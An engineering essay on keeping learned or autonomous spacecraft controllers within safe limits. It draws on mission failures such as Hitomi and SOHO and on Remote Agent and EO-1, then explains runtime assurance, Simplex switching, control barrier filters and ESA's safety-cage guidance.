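The computer on Clementine, a small American probe, hung on 7 May 1994 while the thrusters were firing. The probe had finished mapping the Moon and was preparing to leave for an asteroid. A time limit in the flight software should have shut the thrusters off, but it ran on the same computer. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, but the flight software did not use it. By the time operators on the ground forced a restart, the probe was spinning at about 80 revolutions a minute and had no fuel left to stop the spin.

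An online list of software failures, *awesome spaceflight software best practices*, reports that the thrusters used up the fuel in 11 minutes. It adds that the errors had escaped detection because the team's verification tools were configured differently from the spacecraft. The limit on the thrusters was sensible, and a simple circuit outside the computer could have enforced it.

A separate computer would not have been enough to protect Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope in low Earth orbit. On 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch, it turned to a new target. Its attitude software then settled on an estimate that the satellite was rotating at about 21.7 degrees per hour, when it was holding still. The software used the reaction wheels to counter the estimated rotation, which set the satellite rotating.

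Hitomi carried sensors that could have exposed the error. Its star tracker compared its view with a map of the sky, but the software rejected readings that disagreed too much with its own estimate of the spacecraft's attitude. Hitomi also had Sun sensors, but the check on whether the solar panels faced the Sun used the estimated attitude instead of those sensors, so it found no problem.

A limit on the rotation rate would not have helped either. Hitomi's false rotation was 0.006 degrees per second, far below the 20 degrees per second at which InnoCube's neural network is shut off. But in four hours, a satellite rotating that slowly turns 87 degrees, enough to put its panels edge-on to the Sun. To catch a slow error like this, a monitor has to measure the quantity that matters, such as the Sun's direction or the current from the panels, with a sensor that the controller's estimate cannot override.

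Hitomi demonstrated in flight the main risk of Rasmussen's proposal for a shared estimate of the vehicle's state. For the few checks needed for the spacecraft's survival, that risk seems worse than having a controller and its monitor work against each other.

### Settings that nobody uses until something breaks

Hitomi could still have survived its bad estimate. The wheels spun faster as they worked against the false rotation, and the electromagnets that normally slow them down could not, because the software calculated their commands from the wrong attitude. When the wheels neared their limit, the satellite switched to a backup mode that uses thrusters to stop the rotation and face the Sun. Instead, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and an extended instrument boom broke off.

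The cause was a set of incorrect control settings for the thrusters. Operators had uploaded them about four weeks earlier because extending the boom had changed how the satellite's mass was distributed, and no one had tested them in a simulator. Normal operation used the wheels, so the error had no effect until the day Hitomi needed its thrusters.

A similar mistake stayed in Mars Global Surveyor's memory for five months. In June 2006, when the spacecraft had been orbiting Mars for nine years, operators tried to correct a small mismatch between the settings stored in its two computers. They wrote the correction to the wrong place in memory, which damaged two other settings: the limit on how far the solar panels could swing and the direction for the main antenna in safe mode.

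On 2 November, a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software treated this as a jammed joint and put the orbiter in safe mode, in an attitude that left one of its two batteries in direct sunlight, where it overheated. The power software responded as if the battery were overcharged and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both ran down within about 12 hours. The second damaged setting left the antenna pointing the wrong way, so the operators never saw the temperature rise.

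NASA's review board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures could not have caught the mistake. It also found that the safe-mode response did not ensure a thermally safe attitude. The orbiter's attitude was meant to protect its power supply, but it overheated a battery. That attitude would have passed a test that checked only whether the panels faced the Sun.

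In both cases, operators had changed the fallback after launch, so tests before launch could not have found the problem. After any upload that changes a safe-mode setting, operators should rerun safe mode in a ground simulator with the exact values now in the spacecraft's memory. The Mars Global Surveyor case also shows why those settings should be stored apart from routine ones, so that a single bad write cannot both trigger safe mode and disable part of it. The same precautions apply to the limits around a learned controller, because operators will probably want to adjust those limits whenever they upload a new network.

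The loss of Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe bound for the Moon, looks related, though the official explanation is less detailed. The probe lost contact the day after its launch in February 2025, and NASA ended the mission that July. NASA said in its closing statement that the solar panels were not properly facing the Sun and the batteries had run down. The first job of a safe mode is to hold an attitude that keeps the spacecraft powered, and the probe evidently did not do this. It is unclear from the statement whether the safe mode, the ordinary attitude control or something else was to blame.

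### Leaving safe mode

SOHO, a joint European and American solar observatory, was nearly lost for good in June 1998 while its operators were trying to return it to normal operation. The investigation board (NASA/ESA, 1998) blamed mistakes on the ground and reported that "there were no anomalies on-board the SOHO spacecraft" (quoted in ESA, 1998).

The trouble began with changes to the command sequences. According to ASK Magazine (2013), NASA's project management magazine, the operators made them to lengthen SOHO's working life after the mission won an extension. Two errors slipped in. One left the fault detection on a gyroscope, Gyro B, at a setting 20 times too high. The other left Gyro A, which SOHO needed for recovering from its emergency mode, spun down to save wear. The rest took about five and a half hours, given here in US Eastern time:

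1. At 7:16 p.m. on 24 June, Gyro B's faulty setting caused a false alarm, and SOHO entered its emergency mode. The operators found and corrected the setting. They did not notice that Gyro A had stopped.
2. They started the recovery, in which the controller took its roll rate from Gyro A. The stopped gyroscope still gave a small constant reading. The thrusters fired to cancel it, and SOHO began to roll. Gyro B, now working properly, detected the roll and triggered the emergency mode again at 10:35 p.m.
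3. The operators saw that the two gyroscopes disagreed. They decided that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off.
4. They started the recovery once more, with nothing left to detect a fast roll. SOHO turned away from the Sun and entered its emergency mode for the third time at 12:38 a.m. Contact ended five minutes later.

Like Hitomi's controller, SOHO's was cancelling a rotation that did not exist. An independent monitor on SOHO detected the error, but the operators turned the monitor off. The board concluded that checking at any time in those five hours whether Gyro A was spinning would have prevented the loss of control.

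SOHO entered safe mode three times in one evening. The JPL statistics leave out such cascades, which may be the most dangerous pattern. A second safe mode soon after the first suggests that the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. The sensible response is to stop the recovery and check a third source of information, such as the Sun sensors or the power from the panels, before deciding which of two gyroscopes is correct.

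The operators had little reason to hurry. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, writes that Cassini's fault protection gave its team two weeks to respond. The team may need much of that time, because diagnosing a fault can mean comparing hundreds of data streams with old records and design documents. Morgan recommends automated tools and recovery procedures written in advance to shorten the work. Pujari and colleagues also suggest that operations teams resolve faults faster, because every hour in safe mode is a loss in their model. SOHO is a good reason to save that time through preparation rather than by skipping the diagnosis.

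Operators will face the same decision with learned controllers. When a monitor flags a danger to the satellite and shuts off a neural network, the network's commands will still look reasonable to its designers. If operators raise the limit or disable the monitor to resume the experiment, they repeat the third step on SOHO's list. They would do better to reproduce the event on the ground first, then switch the network back on with the monitor still active.

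*SOHO's recovery* describes how specialists from ESA and the company that built the spacecraft gathered in the Netherlands within hours of losing it. Radar found SOHO spinning slowly in July, and a faint radio signal followed in August. The engineers charged the batteries, thawed the frozen fuel and had the spacecraft facing the Sun again in mid-September.

Most recoveries are much less eventful. Juno also entered safe mode twice in quick succession in April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it, probably because of Jupiter's radiation belts. Its response worked both times. The operators restored the fast data link, then ran diagnostics on the flight software before they resumed collecting science data. Juno had also recovered from its two earlier safe modes at Jupiter, in 2016 and 2022.

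## How was planning software kept under fault protection on earlier missions?

NASA gave planning software control of two working spacecraft years before anyone flew a neural network as an attitude controller. Remote Agent commanded the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment ran on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite in low Earth orbit, from 2003 until NASA retired the satellite in 2017. Both systems worked out their own commands on board, so operators could not review each command before the spacecraft carried it out. On both missions, engineers kept the existing fault protection underneath the new software, with the authority to overrule it.

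### What Remote Agent did

Deep Space 1 was a test flight for new technology, including an ion engine. Operators normally control such a probe with a timed list of commands, but they gave goals to Remote Agent instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals for the flight test: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine.

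Three programs carried out these goals. The planner searched for a schedule that met the goals and followed the rules in a written model of the spacecraft, such as "do not take pictures while thrusting". A plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce. The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them to the flight software and checked the results. A diagnosis module called Livingstone tracked the same commands and used its own model to predict the sensor readings. When the actual readings differed from the prediction, it looked for the most likely broken part that would explain them and proposed a repair.

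If the camera failed to switch on, for instance, Livingstone might suggest sending the command again. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the rest of the plan, held the spacecraft in a standby state and had the planner make a new plan that allowed for the fault. An ordinary probe would often have gone into safe mode at this point, but Remote Agent was meant to resume operations by itself (F2 on the European scale).

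### Limits on its authority

The flight team let Remote Agent operate only the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and a set of power switches. Its model allowed only turns that kept the solar panels pointed at the Sun. In March 1999, two months before the test, the project also barred it from switching off the camera because of concerns about temperature.

Every message between Remote Agent and the flight software passed through a small program in the flight software. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, a single command from either the ground or the onboard fault protection could make this program cut off all communication at once and then stop Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues write that this helped convince the project that controllers could easily regain control of the spacecraft.

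Remote Agent repaired faults itself, so it and the existing fault protection could both respond to the same fault, the conflict that Rasmussen later warned about. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than the fault protection's so that Remote Agent would try to repair a fault first. If it took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault.

The team reasoned that, with this off switch in place, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft in only two ways: by using up the memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending a bad command. They tested the off switch with a script written to use up those resources. To guard against bad commands, engineers from each subsystem read through the commands issued in rehearsals, and a program checked them against the flight rules. Neither check could cover a command that Remote Agent had never issued in a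 rehearsal.

### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on 17 May. Its planner soon backtracked much more in its search than it had in a rehearsal the day before, which alarmed the team. The plan was correct, and the team later found that the spacecraft's list of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, some 20 hours into the run, operators saw that the ion engine was still firing when Remote Agent should have stopped it. They used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run. By late afternoon they had the cause. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain it as a fault in how two tasks in the executive waited for each other:

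1. Task A checks a counter to see whether task B has sent a new signal. It finds none and prepares to sleep until the next one.
2. Before task A falls asleep, task B sends its signal.
3. Task A falls asleep, having missed the signal.
4. Task B waits for a reply that task A will send only after it wakes.

The remedy is to make the check and the falling asleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

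Nothing triggered the onboard protection, because the probe was healthy and Remote Agent was still sending telemetry. A check on outgoing commands would also have missed the error, which was a command that Remote Agent never sent. The executive had a task that set a timer to stop the engine, but the timer, like Clementine's thruster limit, depended on the software that had failed. Some extra hours of gentle thrust did no harm in deep space, but a missing command to stop a reaction wheel could do much more damage.

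Havelund's group had found the same mistake in another part of the executive in 1997. They used a model checker, a program that works through every order in which a set of tasks could run. Translating the code for the checker took about 12 weeks of work. The programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after that study had ended. After the failure, the group found the bug in a weekend, with only a hint about where it was.

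More than 300 hours of ordinary system testing had missed it. If failures come at random at a steady rate, 300 hours without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one per 100 hours. At that rate, a 20-hour run would still have an 18 percent chance of failing.

### The six-hour run

The team quickly wrote a fix, but the project refused to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. The team then designed and rehearsed a new six-hour test overnight, and the project agreed to run it with the bug still in place. The project judged a second deadlock very unlikely, based on experience with the ground testbeds. One failure in roughly 320 hours of ground and flight running suggests about a 2 percent chance in six hours, but counting only the 20 hours of flight raises that to 26 percent. One failure is too little evidence to tell which estimate was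 closer, but the asteroid list had already shown that the testbed and the spacecraft could differ. The team prepared a procedure for completing most of the test if the deadlock came back.

The problem did not recur when the test ran on Friday 21 May. Remote Agent correctly distinguished a simulated sensor failure from a failure of the device the sensor was measuring. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes how it switched to a different set of thrusters when a simulated fault left one stuck off. A real fault also occurred when a message about the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent. This made its estimate of the engine's state wrong but turned out to be harmless. The earlier two-day run had met about 70 percent of the test's objectives, and this six-hour run met the rest.

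People who worked on Remote Agent disagree about what it achieved beyond that. Nayak and colleagues believed in 1999 that it had made NASA mission teams more willing to fly highly autonomous software. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster", and noted that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since. EO-1's long service supports Nayak and colleagues' view, at least for satellites in Earth orbit.

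### Four layers on Earth Observing-1

EO-1's software could choose new observations based on earlier ones. In a test on 1 April 2004, the satellite was to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copy the image from its recorder into memory. One classifier would then label the scene as snow, water, ice or land, and another would check for cloud. If the result passed a threshold set by scientists, the software would request more images of the bay. Some of EO-1's classifiers were support vector machines, models that learn from labelled examples how to separate categories. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the first uses of machine learning on a spacecraft.

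A request from a classifier had to pass through several layers before anything on the satellite moved. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe how each layer checked the one above it:

- The planner, CASPER, worked on a scale of tens of minutes. It added a request to the schedule only if it could satisfy the constraints on power, memory, temperature and so on.
- The executive, SCL, worked on a scale of seconds. It checked the satellite's actual state before each command, then checked that the command had taken effect.
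- A software bridge carried the commands to the flight software. Operators could tell it to block them all, or to shut down the planning software.
- The flight software's own fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source, including operators, and could put the satellite in a safe state.

The team asked specialists in each subsystem to list hazards, then added a safeguard at every level where practical. Tran and colleagues give two examples.

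| Where the check is | Instrument stays on too long | Instrument faces the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" as a pair | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and switches it off | Refuses to start a turn if the covers are open |
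| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state |

Having four checks helps less if they share a mistake. The team wrote the models for the planner and the executive from the same operations documents, and generated some of the redundant checks automatically. An error in a document could therefore have reached both layers. The satellite's fault protection was more independent because it predated the planning software. The team still didn't want to rely on it, because they knew it might not cover every hazard.

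### What went wrong on EO-1

Tran and colleagues report four anomalies in detail, and in all of them the software was too cautious or misread the satellite's state.

In the Prudhoe Bay test, a timing bug in the flight software caused the executive to record a successful image copy as a failure. The planner and executive then responded as designed to the false failure. The planner removed the cloud check, which was still an hour away. It had already sent the command for the other classifier, so the executive blocked that command.

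In July 2004, the executive would not start a downlink. Its model required the radio's voltage and current to be at their working levels before the radio was switched on, which is impossible. Tests had missed the error because the ground testbed had no radio and simulated one that was always on. Operators started the downlink by hand. The executive also did not erase the images from the recorder, which was correct given that its own downlink had not run.

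The anomaly of 31 January 2005 is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ground override. Operators had correctly switched on the radio by hand for an unscheduled contact. The planner's next contact began with switching on the radio, which was possible in its model only if the radio was off, so the planner deleted the contact. It did not restore the contact after the operators switched the radio off, because adding an activity so close to its start time was risky, and the operators lost a later chance to reach the satellite. On a satellite with an untrusted controller, the planner should not be able to delete contacts.

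The last case, in February 2005, involved only a repeated command. The processor was busy, so the executive did not register that an instrument cover had closed, and it sent the command to close it again.

These cases are evidence that the arrangement failed safely when its models were wrong, which was the most common kind of error. None of them shows a layer stopping a command that would have damaged the satellite. NASA also tried an updated version of Livingstone on EO-1 from late 2004, but it was not running during these anomalies. It monitored the satellite and not the planning software, so it could not have detected all of them anyway.

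The software began as an experiment and proved useful enough that by 2006 it was EO-1's main operations software. Operators could send it requests for observations instead of preparing detailed command sequences. It could also act on something it detected between contacts. According to the Space.com article *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, it identified the lava pool at the summit of Mount Erebus in Antarctica by itself during a pass.

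### How well does the precedent fit a neural network?

Remote Agent and EO-1's planner both used models that engineers could read. When EO-1's executive blocked the downlink, the team found the faulty constraint and deleted it. Engineers cannot repair a neural network this way, because the cause of a fault is spread over thousands of parameters. The usual repair is more training, which may change other behaviour as well.

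Bernard and colleagues admit that they had no method for describing how Remote Agent would behave in new situations, even though its models were readable. Late in testing, they found that the planner sometimes searched so inefficiently that it ran out of time. It might have had to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day run, so they picked 88 test cases around the moments when the form of the plan would change. From these they estimated that it would fail at about 0.5 percent of start times. The deadlock was not in the models. Readable models mainly helped the teams fix errors they had already found. The off switch, the bridge and the satellite's own fault protection are the parts of the design that carry over best, because they did not depend on anyone understanding the planner.

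The difference in authority matters more. EO-1's learned classifiers chose observations, while conventional software turned the spacecraft. A wrong label would at worst waste an image or miss an event, because the planner scheduled the request under the same constraints as any other. The layers also had seconds or minutes to work, and each command came with conditions they could check, such as closed covers before a turn. Checking a network that sends a torque command to the wheels every second is much harder, because almost any one torque is acceptable and the danger is in the rotation that many of them build up.

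ESA's OPS-SAT, a CubeSat launched in December 2019, offered a way to try learned control at that level because outside teams could test risky software on it. Experiments ran on a powerful computer separate from the simpler one that kept the satellite running, so operators could shut down a failed experiment and recover the satellite. Airbus proposed HOPAS, an attitude control experiment in which a network would add a correction to a conventional controller's command and keep learning in flight. ESA's *HOPAS (Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy)* describes the conventional controller as part of the safety design, because operators could turn off the learned part and still have a working controller.

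HOPAS had a budget of 50,000 euros and set out to close the control loop in orbit. ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022), the project's final presentation, lists early conclusions from the first flight tests. However, Djebko and colleagues report that full closed-loop control by the network stayed in simulation and ground tests, and they don't give a reason. HOPAS was harder to approve than a fixed controller would have been, because a network that keeps learning in orbit soon differs from the one engineers tested on the ground. The InnoCube team avoided that problem by finishing all the training before uploading the network.

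## How can a simple monitor keep an untrusted controller within limits?

A monitor can keep a controller within limits without modeling how the controller works. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state the satellite would end up in and checks whether a trusted backup could still keep it safe from there. The command goes through if the backup could; otherwise, the backup takes over. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It suits a neural network that drives reaction wheels because the monitor tracks the rotation that builds up as well as each torque.

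One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already protects fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, describes how Auto GCAS predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the same method works when a neural network is in control.

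### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes how to combine a controller that performs well with one that engineers can trust. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combination gains the features of the complex controller and keeps the safety of the simple one. This design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

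- An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally steers the vehicle.
- A backup controller, simple enough to verify, has a safe command ready at every step.
- A monitor applies a decision rule that determines which command reaches the actuators.

In a basic version from the tutorial, the decision rule has four steps:

1. Read the satellite's current state $x$ and the network's command $u$.
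2. Use a model of the satellite's motion to predict the next state, $x' = F(x, u)$.
3. If the backup could keep the satellite within its limits from $x'$ onward, send $u$.
4. Otherwise, send the backup's command.

Suppose the satellite starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. If the monitor accepts the network's command, it has already checked that the next state is also one of these. If it rejects the command, the backup takes over from the current state, from which it can keep the satellite safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Because this proof doesn't depend on the network, operators can upload a new network without verifying the monitor and backup again.

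The check has to come before the command takes effect because a satellite can't undo a turn. In other uses of the same idea, the check can come afterward because a bad result only wastes time. For example, a computer can run a fast but unproven sorting program, check the result, and run a slow, proven program if the list is out of order.

### Why the switch has to come before the limit

A satellite can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

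Their tutorial therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set $A$ contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment. The recoverable set $R$, which they call the safe set, contains the states from which the backup never breaks a limit:

$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t; x) \in A \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

Here $\phi_b(t; x)$ is the state the satellite reaches if the backup takes over at $x$ and runs for time $t$. The monitor has to keep the satellite inside $R$, which is smaller than $A$ because the actuators have limited strength.

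Suppose a satellite carries a sensor that must stay at least 45 degrees away from the Sun, and the satellite is turning the sensor straight toward this exclusion zone at a rate $w$. The backup can slow the turn by $a$ degrees per second every second, after a delay $t$ for sensing, calculation and the response of the wheels. The satellite turns through $wt$ degrees during the delay and $w^2/(2a)$ degrees while braking. The monitor must switch while the remaining margin $m$, the angle between the sensor's direction and the edge of the zone, still satisfies

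$$m > \frac{w^2}{2a} + wt.$$

A satellite turning at 1 degree per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and braking of 0.05 degrees per second squared, turns 2 degrees during the delay and 10 while braking, 12 in total. To keep the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun, the monitor must therefore switch before the sensor comes within 57 degrees. If the monitor waited until 45 degrees, the sensor would stop only 33 degrees from the Sun.

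| Rate of turn (degrees per second) | Margin needed (degrees) | Angle from the Sun at the switch (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 57 |
| 2 | 44 | 89 |

The margin grows so quickly because the braking angle depends on the square of the rate. A fixed boundary would have to be wide enough for the fastest turn, and at 2 degrees per second it would keep the sensor from pointing at almost half the sky. The formula lets the satellite point much closer to the Sun when it turns slowly.

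A 12-degree margin is also slightly too small for an untrusted controller. The calculation assumes that the spacecraft turns at a steady rate during the 2-second delay, but a faulty network might still be speeding up the turn. If the network can accelerate the turn as hard as the backup can brake it, the required margin rises to 14.2 degrees.

Finally, the backup must leave the satellite in a state that stays safe. A satellite that keeps one side facing the Earth turns once per orbit, or about 0.06 degrees per second at InnoCube's altitude. If the backup stopped the satellite's rotation relative to the Earth instead of the stars, the sensor could still turn another 10 degrees toward the Sun in under three minutes.

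### When the model or the estimate is wrong

The proof holds for the modelled satellite, but the real one may behave differently. If a wheel fault halves the braking to 0.025 degrees per second squared, a satellite that switches with 12 degrees left enters the zone at about 0.7 degrees per second and stops 10 degrees inside it. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model.

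Engineers can allow for this by giving the model a range of possible behaviour and planning for the worst case. A monitor designed for the weaker braking switches at 22 degrees and protects the satellite even after the wheel fault, but on a healthy satellite it takes control much earlier than necessary. It also gives no protection against a fault worse than the one the engineers planned for.

A wrong estimate of the satellite's state can be just as dangerous. A monitor that relied on an estimate like Hitomi's would apply a correct formula to a wrong number, so it needs its own sensor, even a crude one. A simple light sensor that measures the Sun's direction to within 5 degrees would raise the margin in the example only from 12 to 17 degrees.

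The backup can also be faulty, as it was on Hitomi, where the thrusters were set wrongly. The recoverable set may then be empty, and no switching time would help.

### Finding the recoverable set

One line of algebra gives the recoverable set for one axis and one limit. A satellite's full motion involves at least three angles and three rates, plus the speed of each wheel. For a satellite with three wheels, dividing each of these nine quantities into ten ranges gives a billion combinations to check. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that most methods of deriving a safe controller suffer from this rapid growth in combinations and from large approximation errors. Engineers can instead use a smaller set that they can prove safe, but the monitor will then reject many harmless commands.

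The alternative is to simulate the backup in flight. At each step, the monitor starts the simulation from the state that the network's command would produce. It then checks that the satellite stays within its limits on the way and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. For a turning satellite, these could be states of rest. For a spacecraft flying near another, the tutorial uses elliptical paths around the other spacecraft that need no thrust and stay at a safe distance.

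This method needs much less work before launch and adapts more easily to changed conditions. However, it uses more computing time in flight, and small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the monitor predicts. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

With simulation, the backup also doesn't have to be trustworthy if the monitor checks each complete recovery plan before relying on it. Any program can then propose the plans, even another neural network, as long as the checking program and its model can be trusted. When the proposing program fails to find a new plan, the satellite carries out the last one that passed.

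### Switching and its side effects

A monitor that switches back to the network as soon as the danger has passed can cause chatter, or rapid alternation between the network and the backup. The network pushes toward the limit, the backup pushes away from it, and the wheels keep reversing. One remedy is to separate the two thresholds, so that the backup takes control at a margin of 12 degrees, for example, and gives it back at 20. Another is to latch the switch, so that the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. On a satellite, the condition could be a command from operators.

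In their 2026 paper on spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish backups by what they can do. A recovery backup prevents one kind of violation, such as pointing at the Sun, but cannot continue the mission. A reversionary backup is another complete controller, usually a conventional one, that can finish the task, though less well than the network. The conventional controller in ESA's HOPAS experiment could have served as one. A reversionary backup is harder to verify than a braking manoeuvre, so it makes sense to carry both and keep the manoeuvre for emergencies.

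False alarms can lead people to turn off a system that works. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably have that effect. The requirements therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. To define an unnecessary intervention, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. This led to a rule that the system should act only within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash. A satellite can be given more margin than a low-flying fighter, but its operators may also lose patience, as SOHO's operators did with a monitor that was correct.

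### Filtering a command

A filter doesn't replace the network's command. It makes the smallest change that keeps the satellite recoverable. To do this, it uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge, and chosen so that some available command always satisfies

$$\dot h(x, u) + k\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$, and $k$ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $kh$.) The inequality lets the satellite move toward the edge, but the maximum allowed speed shrinks as it gets closer. At the edge, where $h = 0$, the satellite can't go any further out.

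At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If the network asks for $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter sends

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u) + k\,h(x) \ge 0,$$

with $u$ also limited to what the actuators can deliver. For many vehicles the condition is linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

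In the Sun example, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is $h = m - w^2/(2a)$, the margin that would be left after braking to a stop. If $u$ is the acceleration toward the Sun, the margin shrinks at the rate $w$, and $w$ grows at the rate $u$. The inequality then becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{k\,h}{w} - 1\right)$$

whenever the satellite is turning toward the Sun. With $k$ set to 0.1 per second and a turn rate of 1 degree per second, the filter works like this:

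| Margin left (degrees) | Highest acceleration allowed (degrees per second squared) | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | None |
| 20 | 0 | It can't speed up the turn |
| 15 | −0.025 | It must brake at half strength |
| 10 | −0.05 | It must brake at full strength |

A simple switch would do nothing until 10 degrees were left and then brake fully. The filter starts braking sooner, but more gently. A larger $k$ makes it start later. With $k$ at 1 per second, the filter would not interfere with this turn until 12 degrees were left.

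The plain margin $m$ would not work as $h$, because a torque changes the rate of turn first and the angle only later. The inequality would therefore not constrain the command.

A limit on rotation is easier. The tutorial defines $h$ as a fixed limit minus the satellite's rotational energy. Without torque, this energy stays constant, so doing nothing is always a valid backup. This supports InnoCube's approach of shutting off a network that spins the satellite too fast. A freely tumbling body's rotation speed can vary even while its energy stays constant, so the energy limit must be low enough to keep the speed within its own limit.

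Filters can also handle several limits in one calculation. Separate switches might give conflicting orders. For instance, one might turn a sensor away from the Sun while another turns the solar panels back toward it. Some aircraft systems resolve such conflicts by dealing with the most critical limit first, which can mean breaking another.

Where the network sits in the control system restricts the choice. Hobbs and colleagues note that if a network only sets attitude targets, a monitor at that level cannot filter torques. It has to replace the target or change the network's input, and it usually intervenes earlier than necessary.

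### The European safety cage

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) applies the same approach to whole space systems and calls it a safety cage. Its terms correspond closely to those above. A safety invariant is a condition that leaves time to avoid a catastrophe as long as it holds. A safety rule pairs a condition with an intervention, which can be an inhibition (blocking a change, such as a command to start a turn) or an action (forcing a change, such as braking).

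Engineers start with a failure analysis that lists how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. For each serious failure, they choose the intervention that limits the model least. The handbook offers these building blocks, most with an example:

| Building block | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Block any command that would raise the pressure in a propulsion pipe above its limit |
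| Voting | Compare a model's estimate of a Moon lander's height with a conventional one, and favour the conventional one near the surface |
| Performance monitoring | Look for drift or sudden jumps in the model's output |
| Reference software | Check the size of an orbit-keeping burn against the laws of physics |
| Redundant software | Use a less precise but more stable program when the model is unsuited to the situation |
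| Reference hardware | Use temperature sensors to confirm which side of the spacecraft faces the Sun |
| Physical gate | Fit a switch that trips if the current is too high |
| Distribution check | Compare new inputs with the training data |
| Human veto | Have a person approve a launch plan |

Monitoring software checks the model's input for missing or malformed values and for shifts away from the training data. While the model runs, the software tracks memory use, processor load and errors such as division by zero. At the output, it counts invalid results and records how close the model comes to the limits of the cage. The last measurement resembles the "high water marks" that JPL wants from ordinary monitors.

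When one spacecraft approaches another in orbit, a model might estimate the distance between them from camera images. Conventional navigation software then calculates limits within which the true distance should lie. If the model's estimate falls outside those limits, the fault protection system can ignore the model and use other sensors, or move the spacecraft away.

ECSS's advice on the cage is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". For the more critical uses, the cage should share as little hardware with the model as possible, so that one power or memory fault doesn't disable both. Engineers should check the backup's path from danger to safety, because it may pass through unsafe states. They can also penalise the network during training for approaching the cage's limits, which addresses Rasmussen's worry about two control systems working against each other.

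The handbook is non-binding and excludes category A, the most critical software, which includes any software that could cause a catastrophe with nothing else in place to prevent it. A network in such a role can drop to category B if an independent safeguard compensates for its failures. But if that safeguard is software, ECSS's rules put it in category A. A software cage around the network therefore has to meet the standard that the network couldn't, which is feasible only if the cage is conventional and small.

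### Monitors that judge performance

A limit on the Sun angle says nothing about whether a network is doing its job well. Performance monitors try to estimate this, and some do it by out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far an input lies from the data used in training. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how its quantities vary together. It can flag an unusual combination of ordinary values. A fast rotation and slow wheels might each be common in training, for example, but never have occurred together.

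Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested both kinds of input check on a drone at the German Aerospace Center. A network searched the drone's camera images for mannequins that stood in for people near a landing site. The team defined the network's intended conditions as a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera pointing nearly straight down. They flew the drone inside and outside those conditions.

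| | All flights | Intended conditions only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins found | 51 percent | 87 percent |
| Share of detections that were correct | 74 percent | 96 percent |

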